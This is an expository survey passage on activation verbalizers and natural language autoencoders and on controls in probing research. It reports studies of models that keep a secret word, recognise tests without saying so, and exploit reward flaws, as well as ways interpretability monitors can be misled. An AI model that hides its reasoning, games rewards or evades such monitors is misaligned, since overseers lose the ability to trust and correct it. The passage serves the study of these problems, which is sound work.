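A researcher who builds a probe or a contrastive direction must first choose which property to look for. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so it can mention properties that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used one when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to find cases where Claude recognised that it was being tested but did not write that it had.

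Verbalizers have far more capacity than the probes that researchers argued about in 2019 and 2020. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property learns 4,097 numbers if there are 4,096 activations. A verbalizer made from a model with 8 billion parameters has about two million times as many. An MLP probe learns facts only from its labels, but a verbalizer also has facts from its training as a language model, such as that people in the United States pay in dollars. If it can detect from the activations that a text mentions the United States, it can name the currency whether or not the target (the model under study) represents it. This power is an advantage under the 2020 argument for using the strongest probe, but a problem for anyone who wants to know what the target represents.

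### Verbalizers that answer questions

In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers tell a target model to do something, such as construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and store its activations. They then use questions with known answers to train a verbalizer to answer questions about the target's behaviour from those activations.

Activation oracles, which followed in 2025, use the same design with more varied training. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how one works. The target reads a prompt, and the researcher stores its activations *h* at the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer, the researcher adds the target's activations to the oracle's activations *r* at the placeholders, after rescaling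 them to the same length:

*r*′ = *r* + *s*‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖

where *s* is normally 1. The oracle then writes its answer. Its training set has about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words around the stored activations.

In Patchscopes, an older method, the researcher inserts an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and has a model continue the text. This needs no training if the activation comes from the same model.

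### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers reveal anything about the target that a reader of its input could not work out. One of them was Saphra, who had co-written *Pareto Probing*. They began with a task from earlier studies, in which the verbalizer has to supply a fact about something in the text, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text itself and no activations. These are the shares of correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

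| Fact | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a dish | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
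| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LatentQA and the text-only baseline tied on average. With a Ministral model, the baseline scored 0.68 and LatentQA scored 0.61. LatentQA must have used the activations, because they were its only source of information about which country or athlete the text mentioned. But it could have recovered the text from them and answered from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training another model to rebuild the text from the activations at layer 15, then giving the result to an ordinary Llama model. The last column shows that the Llama model did as well with the rebuilt text as with the original. They write that rebuilding the text always beat verbalization when both methods used a single layer, but in their results LatentQA did better on both questions about athletes.

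They then created tests in which the target was trained on facts that the verbalizer had not seen. They invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target on biographies of them. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, this fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In a third version, the names and attributes were entirely made up, and both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

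Finally, the researchers taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer as well, or to the verbalizer alone. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers scored no lower when the target model had no information about the people, although faithful descriptions of its activations would have scored close to zero.

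The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence because they come from a version with more possible answers, and a verbalizer is very unlikely to produce an invented word it has never seen. The activations may also have contained little information about the answers. When the target model had learned the facts, a linear probe picked the right answer from at most ten options only 18% to 38% of the time. Chance also helps Patchscopes, because it makes one attempt per layer and succeeds if any attempt contains the answer.

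These tests closely resemble those in the dispute over probes. The text-only baseline omits the activations, as Adi and colleagues had omitted the sentence vector. A verbalizer can work out the text and give an answer it learned in its own training, much as Hewitt and Liang's MLP could identify a word and give its memorised tag. The fantasy facts serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because when only the verbalizer has learned them, any success must come from the verbalizer.

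The earlier remedy of using a smaller probe does not work for verbalizers, because they need world knowledge to write sensible descriptions.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. A verbalizer turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*, and a reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to turn it back into *h*. Training minimises the average of

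loss = ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

The researchers report how much of the variance in the activations the reconstructions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always using the average activation.

Both models start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. They first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. It is also penalized for drifting too far from its initial style. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

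Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To check the final versions for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on their ordinary meaning. The verbalizers sometimes copied sentences from the input but could not copy all of it, because the descriptions were shorter.

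The larger problem was confabulation, the invention of content. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Anthropic reported that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details (cited in Zhang and Turner, 2026, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*).

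Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that could help a reader spot false claims. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by another method. They could run these checks only on claims about the input text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is correct.

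### Does confabulation grow with training?

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training, but outside researchers found that it rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and had another language model check each claim against the source text. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. Zhang and Turner found that the share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% in a small Qwen model. Both results may be right, since the studies used different judges and Anthropic's Claude models are much larger.

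Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a text that gave a singer's real name, one verbalizer produced three different false names. The descriptions still contained plenty of information about the text, since a judge who saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

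The loss may be part of the problem. A description that narrows an activation down to two opposite directions is informative, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it, because the two directions average to zero and the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the description. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were.

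Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge to reward verifiable truths and penalise falsehoods for the last 50 rounds of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs.

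### Reading what the text does not contain

Verbalizers confabulate, but they can also report information that is not in the input. The best evidence comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs made for the original models, before this training, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions in the trained models.

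Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the same text to the original model and each secret-keeping model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The verbalizer named the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models. The most informative activations came from positions before the user's message, where the text was the same whatever the secret was. The verbalizer had not learned the secret either, so the word must have come from the activations.

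They also tried arithmetic on activations, as in king − man + woman, where the expected word is "queen". The verbalizer's description named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The combination still produced the expected word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the third word's activations alone never did, so the third word alone cannot explain the result. No input text corresponds to such a combination, so the verbalizer cannot have simply recovered the input text.

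A verbalizer is hard to use if nobody can tell when its descriptions of activations are correct. Torrielli and colleagues studied this problem in May 2026 using four activation oracles, which named the secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of samples. They wanted a calibrated measure of confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of them. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both the correct answer "blue" and a wrong answer. When the researchers instead asked each question twenty times and measured how often the most common answer came up, the correct answer scored 75% and the wrong one 10%.

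Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words gave the most useful confidence measure and also raised accuracy, in one case more than doubling it. This method requires a list of possible answers, which turns the oracle back into something like an ordinary classifier. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer the activations came from. For one model, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% with activations from the middle.

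### Predicting behaviour from a description

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict what a model will do. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent could read the transcript and, in some conditions, query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

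None of the tools improved on the transcript alone with any of three families of predicting model. The tools changed the agent's answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. The NLA descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Three of the four researchers had helped develop NLAs, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain these results.

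In October, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguished two tasks for readers of NLA descriptions. Readers did well at the first, identifying which conversation an activation came from. The second was telling a true account of the conversation from a false one that changed a detail or two. This was scored on a scale where 0 was a reader's performance with the wrong evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript.

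The study also included a question that the transcript could not settle: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered little of the information.

Bazzani and Mossing report a more favourable comparison. They had Qwen3-8B judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations held information that it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. A verbalizer is therefore less useful when a stronger model can read the text instead, which is possible when auditing a small model but not when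 auditing the strongest one.

### What does a good reconstruction prove?

The case for NLAs is that rebuilding an activation is a harder test than predicting a label. There are no labels to memorise, and the text has to determine thousands of numbers instead of one category. Training the verbalizer on this test also removes some kinds of invented text. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the verbalizer's initial training data. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 rounds of training, because a sentence that never changes cannot help distinguish one activation from another.

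Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies exactly one book but gives little information about its plot.

Another of Zhang and Turner's experiments shows that this can happen in practice. They had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training and then trained the NLA as usual. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were false. One reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned only from the part of each summary about the last word still reached 67%. Much of a good score can therefore come from information about the last word,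 which anyone can see in the input.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* turns the objection into a proof. Suppose someone swaps the words "true" and "false" in every description, and adds a step that swaps them back before the reconstructor reads the text. The reconstructions and their score stay the same, but a human reader now learns the opposite. No reconstruction score can rule this out. The score checks one high-capacity probe with another, because the reconstructor is also a language model and can learn to interpret systematic falsehoods.

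Anthropic's researchers have evidence besides the score, from experiments in which they edited the NLA's descriptions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations, it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

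These edits show that the reconstructor can produce directions that affect the model. Anthropic's researchers take the second experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded as it would to a new instruction. They raise a similar doubt about evaluation awareness. The NLA found signs of evaluation awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 on which Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They would also become rarer if the NLA were picking up a representation of how artificial a prompt looks, much as Devbunova's probe had responded to format.

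The technical paper is more cautious than Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, which has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

The most practical test was an audit of a Claude model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional study. AI agents with an NLA could discover the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. By Li and colleagues' standard, the audit cannot show whether the information came from the activations or from the verbalizer's memory. An auditor who only needs to find the problem can largely ignore this uncertainty, but it matters a great deal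 to anyone who takes the description as a report of what the model was computing at that token.

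## How common the controls are in 2026, and why some spread

To measure how common the controls are, someone would have to draw a representative sample of probing papers and record which controls each team ran. In May 2026, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu published *Position*, a similar audit of causal claims, such as the claim that a particular circuit produces a particular behaviour. It is separate from the critique of misalignment research with the same short title.

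### An audit of causal claims

An experiment supports a causal conclusion only under certain conditions, which econometricians call identification assumptions. For example, to conclude that Makelov and colleagues' toy network normally uses the diagonal direction, a researcher would have to assume, incorrectly, that the swap did not switch on an unused pathway.

Researchers who attribute a behaviour to one latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) make a different assumption, that the SAE's dictionary matches the features the model uses. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This casts doubt on the idea that there is a single correct dictionary.

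Economists who estimate a causal effect usually state their assumptions first, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. Authors would list their assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or state what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

For the audit, one coder examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover these areas, so they warn against treating the results as rates for the whole field. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Only two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, clearly separated the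 score from the assumptions, and both are critiques of methods.

Two other coders then examined 30 papers and again recorded no section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu regard the absence of such sections as their most robust finding. But these coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows which sections a paper contains, so the 30 papers add little to the result from the ten.

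The coders also disagreed often. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 17 of the 30. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 57% of the time. Given how often each coder used each answer, chance would have produced about 42% agreement, so κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved such disagreements.

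Published critiques of activation patching may have made researchers in that area more careful, as Lin and Liu suggest. By the stricter count, two of seven papers on patching used a score in this way, compared with all six on SAEs and all three on causal abstraction. But seven abstracts are little evidence, and some of the seven may be critiques themselves.

The audit cannot show how many researchers run the controls for probes, because the coders did not record whether a team had trained a probe on random labels, probed a random network or tried a classifier on the text alone. A team could meet Lin and Liu's criteria without running any of these controls, or run all three and still not meet them. Mosbach and colleagues, who counted interpretability papers at two NLP conferences, did not record controls either.

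### Controls in six studies

Individual studies show more directly what researchers did. The six in the table are well-known or recent examples rather than a representative sample, so they illustrate practice but don't show how common each control is. The table lists only the main controls in each study, and the papers' appendices may include others.

| Study | Property | Controls from the critiques of probing | Other checks |
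|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Othello board | Random network, intervention | Training without a quarter of the game tree |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Honesty, utility and others | Intervention | Asking the model directly |
| Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023 | Places and dates | Intervention on single neurons | Leaving out whole countries and centuries |
| Marks and Tegmark, 2023 | Truth | Intervention | Probes trained on likely and unlikely text |
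| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025 | Deception | Text-only baseline | False alarms on ordinary chat |
| Noël, 2026 | Evaluation awareness | Random labels, text-only baseline | 36 framings of the same tasks |

All four studies from 2022 and 2023 include an intervention, but some interventions test much more than others. Li and colleagues changed the state of a square and checked every legal move that should follow. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 7B prompts ending in "19" about when a song, film or book appeared, and held one neuron at a series of fixed values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. They compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. The experiment shows that the neuron affects predicted dates, but not that the model uses the direction their probe learned.

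Gurnee and Tegmark used no random network, random labels or text-only baseline. Li and colleagues used a random network but not the other two controls. They repeated their probes 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 0.1 percentage points at every layer, so luck in training the probes cannot explain the gap between trained and random networks.

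Noël did not intervene because the study was about what the published scores measure, not whether models use the information. It was also a critique of existing work, and one would expect a critic to run more controls than a researcher reporting a discovery.

### The standards in a 2026 review

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability for AI safety and sets six standards for probing. Under these standards, researchers should report control-task baselines, use the simplest probe they can justify, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They should report the trend across layers as well as the best score. They should also test whether the model uses the property, through amnesic probing or activation patching, and their conclusions should distinguish between a property being decodable and the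 model using it. The team includes two of the earlier critics, Elazar and Saphra.

This list applies to probing in general, whereas Belinkov matched each check to a kind of claim in 2021. Following it would have exposed many of the problems that critics found in earlier work, but it leaves out text-only baselines and tests on new kinds of data, which matter most for detectors. Repeating an analysis on different splits would not have revealed the problem with evaluation awareness either, because Noël's directions depended on the framing and hardly on the split.

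Barez and colleagues also omit the control task's rule that every occurrence of a word must keep the same label. They write only that the task assigns random labels to inputs. Without that rule, the control doesn't work even if it becomes standard in the field, because every accurate probe looks selective, as with Probe-Ably's default control.

Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for uses such as finding candidates for causal experiments and flagging cases for further analysis, but inappropriate for evaluating a model's safety. Yet they praise the sleeper-agent probes, arguing that a safety filter has to detect a problem but need not explain it. The two positions are compatible if researchers investigate what a probe flags but don't treat a lack of flags as evidence that the model is safe.

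In their view, probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability, because it cannot show how a model uses the information a probe finds. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had reported in 2025 that researchers often classify probing as a mechanistic method.

The worry about probe capacity is also familiar outside academic papers. A post on an AI safety forum, with Othello-GPT as its main example, explains why a complex probe's success is weaker evidence about the model and describes the point as old news. The post recommends interventions, probes on an untrained copy of the network, and data unlike the training set, but not control tasks. It is only one post, but it suggests that new readers can learn about the caveat without learning about the method NLP researchers built to address it.

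### New versions of the control task

In 2026, some researchers extended control tasks to new problems and found that random labels were not enough by themselves. One such problem is contamination, where a language model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, so its score exaggerates its ability. A probe might detect contamination by separating the suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. But if the unseen questions are newer, the probe can separate the two sets by topic or style. Earlier researchers had separated them that way without using the model at all.

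Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposed two controls: random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences in the text. Braun measured how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, and subtracted the change that surface differences alone would produce. The simpler method of subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time in simulations without contamination, depending on the size of the control set.

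This worked in simulations but not on real models, because the correction was itself uncertain. When Braun estimated it repeatedly, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the scores from random labels did. If the two sources of error are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the difference has a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.64

After this adjustment, a result 2.4 standard deviations from zero is only about 1.5 away. The study's one apparently significant result went from *p* = 0.0075 to *p* = 0.0745, and Braun reported no evidence of contamination in any of the models. Selectivity is also a difference between two measured scores, so it has the same weakness. This matters most for detectors tested on a few dozen examples.

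A control task helps a researcher decide whether to trust a probe's success. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) examined when to believe a probe's failure. They studied probes that detect whether a model's activations distinguish social groups. The probes had AUROCs of about 1 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but their scores fell sharply on ordinary text, where many sentences mention no group.

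The fall does not mean that the model represents gender less clearly. Suppose that 30% of the texts contain a clue and that the probe classifies all of those texts correctly. If we pair a random positive text with a random negative one, there is a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance that neither contains a clue, in which case the probe does no better than chance. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − ½ × 0.49 = 0.755. With few texts, even a real effect may be indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li calculated the smallest share of informative texts that a test can detect, and found that halving this share requires about four times as many texts. An auditor whose test is too small should report that the test was inconclusive, not that the model is unbiased.

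In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a text-only baseline changed the interpretation of a negative result. Sion tested whether a language model that chooses a route also represents the routes it did not choose. A probe identified an unchosen route in 2.0% of 293 test pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. A positive result would also have needed careful interpretation, because a probe that can tell which route the model chose may work out the unchosen one by elimination.

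Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice and the activations for the candidate routes were identical, but the unchosen route that continued was different. A method that used only the choice and those activations would give the same answer in both worlds, so it could be right in at most one. A probe with access to more of the model's activations was right 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

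Even a simple control needs a check on how well guessing can do. In the first plan for this experiment, Sion set the baseline at 25%, assuming that a guesser would get both worlds in a pair right that often. But a guesser that always gives different answers for the two worlds gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. Simulations exposed the mistake before Sion collected the data.

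*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) combined several kinds of control. Robbani compared how far apart demographic groups are in Mistral-7B's activations with how much their answers differ in real surveys, and searched 1,024 attention heads (parallel components of the attention layers) for the closest match. The best of so many heads would look good by luck alone, so Robbani repeated the search with the groups shuffled. On shuffled data, the best correlation could reach 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group. The real maximum was higher for all six kinds.

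Other controls compared the heads with random projections of the same size and with the similarity of the words that name each group. One head still matched the survey answers for five of the six kinds of group after Robbani allowed for word similarity. But when Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the model's predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their error. Editing the activations had the clearest effect on a kind of group whose match with the surveys was among the weakest. As in amnesic probing, finding information in a model was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

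These four studies each have only one or two authors. They show what researchers can do with controls, but they aren't evidence that most researchers use them.

### Why some controls spread

In the better-known studies, interventions were more common than control tasks with random labels. The best explanations, though neither is complete, are that random labels do not suit many newer methods and that interventions support the claims researchers most want to make.

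Random labels may have failed to spread because they fit some methods poorly. They are rare when researchers classify whole texts or use directions they have not trained, and they returned once researchers found something suitable to randomise. Arora and colleagues replaced the correct words with "dog" and "give", Noël flipped the answers that define a direction, and researchers testing verbalizers invented facts about imaginary people. Poor fit is a less likely reason for omitting random-network and text-only baselines, which need almost no adaptation. Gurnee and Tegmark ran neither, although Barenholtz later needed only ready-made word vectors to show how much of their result text statistics could explain.

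Interventions may also have replaced the older checks. Gurnee and Tegmark's study fits this account because they treated single neurons as very strong evidence that the model used place and date. Li and colleagues are a counterexample, since they ran a random network as well as intervening. Arora and colleagues added a control to their interventions in 2024, and Robbani combined interventions and controls in 2026. Interventions are a poor substitute for checks on the data. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false answers using a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, so a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth.

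The turn to detection also explains some choices of control. Someone who wants a reliable detector has little reason to probe a random network or edit activations, but good reason to compare the probe with a model that reads the text. Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this comparison for their production probes, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier compared theirs with GPT-4o. The turn to detection cannot explain missing controls in the studies of 2022 and 2023, though, because most of those were about what models represent.

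Gurnee and Tegmark cited Ravichander and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues cited Belinkov's review and described amnesic probing in a sentence. Both teams therefore knew at least some of the literature, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain their missing controls. Separation between the communities may explain why the forum post leaves out control tasks, but not why the 2026 review leaves out a key detail, since two of its authors had helped develop the critiques. Barez and colleagues describe the communities as converging. If separation was the main cause, the controls should now be becoming more common, but only a count over several years could confirm that.

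The critics' disagreement over a remedy may have discouraged some researchers from adopting one, but disagreement alone does not stop a method from spreading. Selectivity, description length and Pareto curves each had opponents, and a researcher could reasonably have waited for a winner. Barez and colleagues suggest description length as an option but leave it out of their six standards. Interventions spread even though researchers disagreed about them just as sharply. INLP and LEACE gave different answers about where BERT uses parts of speech, and the DAS researchers and the "illusion" critics argued over what a successful edit proves.

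Researchers may skip controls because a control usually makes a positive result less impressive, while a successful intervention makes it more impressive. Saving time is a weaker explanation, because researchers in a hurry should have dropped the most time-consuming checks first. Probing a random network only means running the same analysis again, while a good intervention often requires new data and a new experiment. The wish for impressive results would also explain why the clearest separation of scores from assumptions in Lin and Liu's ten papers came from critics, but critics would run controls anyway because controls are their subject.

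One case suggests that peer review helps controls spread. After reviewers asked how to interpret their scores, Wu and colleagues added a control missing from the original work by searching an untrained copy of Alpaca. Comparing submitted drafts with published versions would show whether this is common.
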